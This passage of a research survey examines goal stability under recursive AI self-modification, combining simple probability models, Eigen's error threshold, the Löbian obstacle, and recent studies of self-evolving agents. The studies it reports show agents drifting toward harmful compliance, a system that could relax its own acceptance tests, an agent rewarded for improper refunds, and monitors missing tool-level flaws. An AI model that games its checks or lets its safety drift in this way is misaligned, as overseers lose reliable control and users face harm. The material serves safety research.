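Dependence between parts can impose a similar limit. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50. If AI makes one of them ten times as cheap, the total falls from $100 to $55. Making it a hundred times as cheap lowers the total only to $50.50. Progress therefore speeds up only temporarily unless AI can also improve the other process. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the component that improves slowest limits a technology in the same way.

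Evolutionary theory can't predict how good directed proposals will be, because biological mutations don't depend on a forecast of their effects. For AI, researchers can measure the accuracy of such forecasts directly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. They expressed the errors relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation made an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

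Complexity could still matter if it makes such predictions worse, and this might explain the drop in accuracy that Ji and Ding found late in their searches. In the example with 1,000 traits, reducing the average forward part of a steered step from 0.04 to 0.01 would cut the hit rate from more than 99% to about 6%.

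## Whether goals stay stable under repeated self-modification

A self-improving AI system could become more capable with each change and still end up pursuing goals its designers never intended. A change that improves one ability can alter other behaviour, including what makes the system safe, just as a pleiotropic mutation affects several traits. One small side effect might not matter, but a system that modifies itself thousands of times could accumulate many of them.

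### How unnoticed errors add up

Suppose each modification has a probability *e* of damaging the system's goal without anyone noticing. If the errors are independent and permanent, the goal survives *k* modifications with probability

(1 − *e*)^*k*

| Chance of unnoticed damage per modification | Goal intact after 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
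| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each modification independently has a 1% chance of changing the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 modifications. Checks that catch nine in ten of these errors raise that chance to about 90%. But after 1,000 modifications, the chance falls to about 37% even with the checks, so they delay the loss of the goal but don't prevent it.

The chance of damage may also depend on the size of the system. Suppose the goal depends on 1,000 parts, and each modification has a one in 100,000 chance of damaging each part. Then *e* is about 1%. If the goal depends on 10,000 parts, *e* is almost 10%, and the goal's chance of surviving 100 modifications falls from 37% to about 0.005%. Growth could therefore make goals less stable even if modifications improved performance as often as before.

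If each modification also has a 10% chance of restoring a damaged goal, and *e* is still 1%, the probability that the goal is intact levels off at about 91% as modifications accumulate.

Modifications can also damage a goal partially. If each one shifts the goal slightly in a random direction, 100 shifts typically add up to ten times the size of one, compared with 100 times if they all point the same way. A training process that keeps rewarding the same shortcut would push the goal in one direction.

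### Eigen's error threshold

Genomes also accumulate copying errors, yet some genes have kept their function for billions of years. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out when selection can preserve information despite such errors. Consider a self-copying molecule of *L* letters, with a probability *u* of miscopying each letter. The chance of a perfect copy is about exp(−*uL*), where exp is the exponential function. If an intact molecule makes *s* times as many copies as a damaged one, the intact version persists only if *s* × exp(−*uL*) is above 1, which means

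*L* < ln(*s*)/*u*

If intact molecules make ten times as many copies as damaged ones and the error rate is 0.1% per letter, the intact version can persist only up to a length of about 2,300 letters. With 2,000 letters, only 13.5% of copies are perfect, but the tenfold advantage makes up for the losses because 10 × 0.135 = 1.35, which is above 1. If all damaged molecules copy themselves equally fast, about 4% of the population stays intact. With 3,000 letters, 5% of copies are perfect, and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the intact version disappears.

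This requires selection to favour the intact version. Without competition between copies, a 2,000-letter message copied along a single line of descent would have less than a 0.005% chance of being intact after five rounds. If damaged molecules copy themselves as fast as intact ones, *s* is 1 and ln(*s*) is 0, so no message of any length persists.

The maximum length depends more on accuracy than on the strength of selection, *s*. Halving the error rate doubles the length, but doubling *s* from 10 to 20 raises it by only 30%.

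### What would select for intact goals

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, scores on programming tasks largely determine which agents become parents. If damage to an agent's goal doesn't change how many problems it solves, the agent is just as likely to have offspring, so *s* is 1. If the damage raises its score, for instance by making it skip a safety check, selection favours the damaged version.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk. If the step that accepts or rejects updates leaves out relevant constraints, it can keep updates that are safe only in the situations that produced them. The survey presents this as a possible cause of drift and does not assume that performance and safety always conflict.

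Developers could require the system to pass a test of its goals before it keeps a change. Selection would then favour whatever the test measures, which may differ from the intended goal. A self-modifying system might also change the test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a revised improvement procedure may relax its own acceptance criteria, so guarantees that held for the old procedure need checking again.

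Another option is to keep a protected copy of the original goals. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents a short statement of values and a set of safety rules. In their main experiments, the software restored both texts before every round, so changes to the wording could not accumulate. But a modified system might interpret the same words differently. Goals learned in training are harder to protect, because restoring the old weights would also undo the improvement.

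### Whether an agent would protect its own goals

A sufficiently capable agent might select its own modifications. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most advanced AI systems would try to preserve their goals, because they would judge any proposed change by the goals they already have. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a library catalogue accurate, and it considers a rewrite that would make it value speed instead. It predicts that the rewritten agent would make more mistakes, and since it still values accuracy, it rejects the rewrite.

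*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a mathematical version of the argument. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent in this model rewrites itself only if it expects a strictly higher score under its current rule. The original agent can do anything the rewritten one could, and it already chooses the actions with the highest expected score. Changing its utility function cannot raise that score, so the agent keeps the one it has.

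The argument assumes that a goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a blackmailer can read an agent's code and see that it would pay. The agent can serve its original goal by rewriting that goal so that paying becomes the worst possible outcome, because the blackmailer then has no reason to threaten it.

The result also depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

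- One judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. It has a reason to adopt a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy.
- Another ignores the effects of modifying itself, so it may change its goals by accident.
- The third foresees those effects and judges them by its current goals. It has no reason to make a harmful change.

Only the third kind supports Omohundro's conclusion, and the analysis assumes that this kind of agent reasons perfectly. In 2020 Tětek and colleagues showed that the guarantee fails for agents with limited reasoning ability, which can gradually become misaligned through self-modification. An agent that wants to keep its goals will avoid changing them on purpose, but it can still change them by mistake. If it overlooks damage in 1% of its modifications, it is as likely to lose its goal as in the first example.

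It is also unclear how well these models describe current AI systems. A language model has no separate utility function that it could inspect and protect. Its behaviour comes from its weights and instructions, and a change to either can affect many kinds of behaviour at once.

### Why proving a successor safe is difficult

An agent could avoid such mistakes by proving every modification safe before making it. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a logical problem with this approach. They considered agents that build successors, which build successors of their own, a repeating pattern that researchers call tiling. *Tiling Agents*, a page on the LessWrong forum, describes the central question as how the first agent can trust that all later ones will have similar goals.

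The difficulty arises in five steps:

1. An agent uses a formal system, T, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. It can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do. But it knows that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe.
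4. To conclude that these actions really will be safe, it needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe". Since it accepts only proofs in T, it has to prove this principle in T.
5. Löb's theorem blocks the proof. For any statement X, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only if T can already prove X.

The agent can therefore establish the principle for a particular action only if T can directly prove that action safe. This defeats the purpose, because the agent wanted to trust its successor without examining each of its actions in advance.

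A special case shows why the theorem is plausible. Let X be the false statement "1 = 2". T can prove that 1 and 2 are different, so if it could also prove "if T proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could prove that it never proves 1 = 2. T would then have proved that it contains no contradictions. Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The successor may be safe, but the agent can't prove it in this way. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation would then reason less powerfully than the one before, which is a poor basis for self-improvement.

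The obstacle may matter less for agents that don't need certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that it doesn't apply to agents that reason in probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties over time. Their agents maximize expected utility using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it received its evidence.

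Systems that rely on tests, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, avoid the obstacle, but tests can miss errors. For a system to have a 90% chance of preserving its goal through a million modifications, its tests could miss damage to the goal in only about one modification in ten million.

### Agents that update their weights, memory and workflow

Researchers have begun to measure how self-modification affects language models' behaviour. Most of these experiments test whether a model refuses harmful requests or respects privacy. These tests cover part of what developers want a system to do, and they can't show whether an underlying goal has changed.

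Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared agents before and after several kinds of self-modification. Safety fell in most comparisons. The table shows three examples. The figures for the computer-use agent, SEAgent, are from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

| What changed | How it changed | Measure | Before | After |
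|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Three rounds of summarising past work | Refuses harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow of a coding system | 20 rounds of optimisation | Refuses harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights of a computer-use agent | Training on tasks based on its own failures | Completes unsafe tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |

The workflow experiment, for example, selected for performance alone. Its search for a workflow that solved more programming problems produced one that wrote three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer. That helps with ordinary programming, but the most detailed answer to a harmful request can also be the most dangerous.

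In the memory experiment, the model's weights didn't change, and the agent only received strategies it had distilled from earlier work. Telling it to treat these memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. That original rate came from an agent with no memory, so some of the drop could come from the longer instructions rather than the content of the strategies.

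Shao and colleagues also followed some systems over time and found both gradual and sudden damage. Two models with 7 billion weights trained for 200 steps on programming tasks they had generated themselves, and tests every ten steps showed their safety gradually declining. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then suddenly got worse by round 60. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. The formula with a constant *e* fits sudden failures like this better than gradual declines.

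The agents also wrote tools and later reused them, which led to unsafe behaviour in 65.5% of cases on average, across eight models and 25 test cases. Many of these failures were security flaws in the tools or missing checks, which can occur without any change in the agent's goals.

### Comparing agents that change with agents that do not

Comparing an agent before and after self-modification can't always show that the modification caused the difference. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each self-modifying agent with one that could not modify itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each sequence of tasks, the self-modifying agent could update its operating instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then stopped the updates and gave both agents new tasks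 that they could complete safely.

The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9%, and the unmodified agents failed none. But this exaggerates the usual difference, because the researchers selected tests that the unmodified agent passed and then revised the tasks to find failures in the self-modifying one.

Counting every version of the tasks tried during this search is more informative. The self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the others failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the self-modifying agent failed, and in 242 only the other one did. The eight-percentage-point difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it may still overestimate the true difference, since the search was looking for tasks that would produce one.

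Self-modification also helped the agents complete more tasks, 47.2% on the selected tests compared with 35.7% for agents that couldn't change. Many of the failures came from applying a useful lesson too widely. One agent, for example, wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the user asked, instead of by default. Agents that could change their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that could change their instructions and 37.1% for those that could change their memory.

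Monitoring can catch some of this damage. For one of the three models, Das and colleagues tested a monitor that checks the agent's reasoning for unresolved risks. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. For agents that could change their tools, it stopped only 54.8% of harmful outputs, because a flaw inside a tool may not appear in the reasoning.

### Training on a model's own answers

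The largest changes came from recursive self-distillation. A model responds to a request that comes with extra text, such as feedback, then learns to respond the same way without that text. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next step, so small changes can accumulate.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two 14-billion-weight models on their own answers to 20 harmful requests, which both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was harmless and did not ask for compliance. Yet with one version of the method, the models' rate of compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. Their performance on mathematics and following ordinary instructions stayed intact.

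The researchers suggest that the extra text slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each update amplifies the change. Their measurements fit this explanation, because the models diverged most from the originals at the start of their answers. Drift in a consistent direction would produce this pattern. When the extra text was an instruction to refuse, the model did not become less safe.

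The experiment shows the worst damage rather than the typical damage, because for each setting the researchers reported the stage of training with the most harmful compliance, leaving out stages at which more than 5% of answers had become nonsense. Training on randomly generated harmless requests caused no misalignment. But the researchers found particular harmless requests that did cause it, so removing obviously harmful material from the training data would not rule it out.

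### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some studies have found more stability, mainly in systems whose weights stay fixed. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions. Each model started with empty instructions and could test a new version before adopting it. In each of 54 runs, the model had either no goal, the goal of becoming happier or the goal of becoming better in whatever sense it chose.

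Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value. The longest run, with GPT-4o, lasted 101 rounds. In a typical round, about 30% of the distinct words in its instructions were new, but the main values remained.

The instructions were not completely stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, they at some point lost the words for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty). When the assigned goal was to become better, an average of 99% of the versions that models wrote mentioned the user, compared with 31% when the goal was to become happier.

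The models' fixed weights probably explain much of the stability. When Stroganov asked five of the models directly about their values, without rewriting, each model's final instructions were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. If a value disappeared from the text, the model could add it back in a later round, much as repair stops errors from accumulating. A system that also changed its weights might lose this protection.

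The study also measured the wording of the instructions, not the models' behavior. In a blind comparison of answers from 20 pairs of successive GPT-4o versions, the judge could not reliably tell the two versions apart in any pair. The many rounds of rewriting may therefore have changed very little, which makes the survival of the stated values less impressive.

Liang and colleagues found clearer effects on behaviour when they let coding agents revise their own values. Some agents started with values that favoured bold changes and others with values that favoured proven methods. The study tested six starting texts, including two controls, with ten runs of 15 rounds for each text. On a programming contest problem, the average final scores of the six groups spanned about 60,000 points when the values stayed fixed, but only about 20,000 when the agents could revise them. The bold agents did worse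 than they did with fixed values, and the cautious ones did better.

The differences that the researchers had introduced therefore became weaker. A preliminary reading found that most of the revised texts had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. This suggests that task-specific content gradually replaced some of the designers' general guidance. The change did not make the agents unsafe, and the experiment did not test how they would behave on other tasks.

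Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, report little drift when a system revised its answers to 189 tasks over as many as 20 rounds. They scored each answer for changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical properties. The average score was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three subject areas, below their limit of 0.44. But this is weak evidence about self-modification, because the system did not change its own weights or instructions. It also stopped whenever drift exceeded the limit, which kept the averages low. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many tasks reached a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

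### How well alignment training carries over

Developers could try to repair a damaged goal with further training. In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, more safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below the model's original level. Whether such repairs work in general depends on how well the training carries over to situations it didn't include.

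*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes training that did carry over to a different task. The researchers taught older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour then fell almost to zero on a test in which the models themselves faced fictional dilemmas. Training on examples that resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A self-improving system that used such a test to select its changes could therefore pass it without becoming safer elsewhere.

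Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If alignment training does generalise poorly, an error in a system's goals could go unnoticed until the system encountered an unfamiliar situation, and the true value of *e* would be higher than tests suggest.

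### More rounds and larger systems

Several of these studies follow a system through many rounds, but only one compares models of different sizes to measure the effect of size.

| Study | What the system changes | Longest sequence | Comparison of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Weights, memory, tools or workflow | 200 training steps | No |
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | Five tasks with updates | No |
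| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Weights | Repeated training on 20 requests | 0.6 to 32 billion weights |
| Stroganov | Instructions | 101 rounds | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Code and value statements | 15 rounds | No |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Answers only | 20 rounds | No |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated their training method on six Qwen3 models. Compliance with harmful requests rose more in larger models, by 64 percentage points in the largest, and fell slightly in the smallest. This is partly because the smaller models already complied more often before the training and had less room to get worse. The researchers also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to the extra text, which gives the training a stronger signal to amplify.

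This is some evidence that goals can become less stable as models grow, but it comes from one family of models and one training method. The experiment also doesn't show whether the larger models had more independent traits, had more dependence between their parts, or were just better at using the text they were given.

None of these studies measures *e*, the chance that a single modification damages a goal unnoticed. To be 95% confident that *e* is below 0.1%, researchers would need to examine about 3,000 independent modifications and find no damage in any. They would also need a better test of the goal than the system's own checks, which by definition miss this damage.

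*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* treats longer sequences of updates as an open problem, particularly when a system also revises the procedure that produces its updates. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* also leaves open whether a system can preserve a safety property from round to round if no human influences its goals, feedback, updates or actions.
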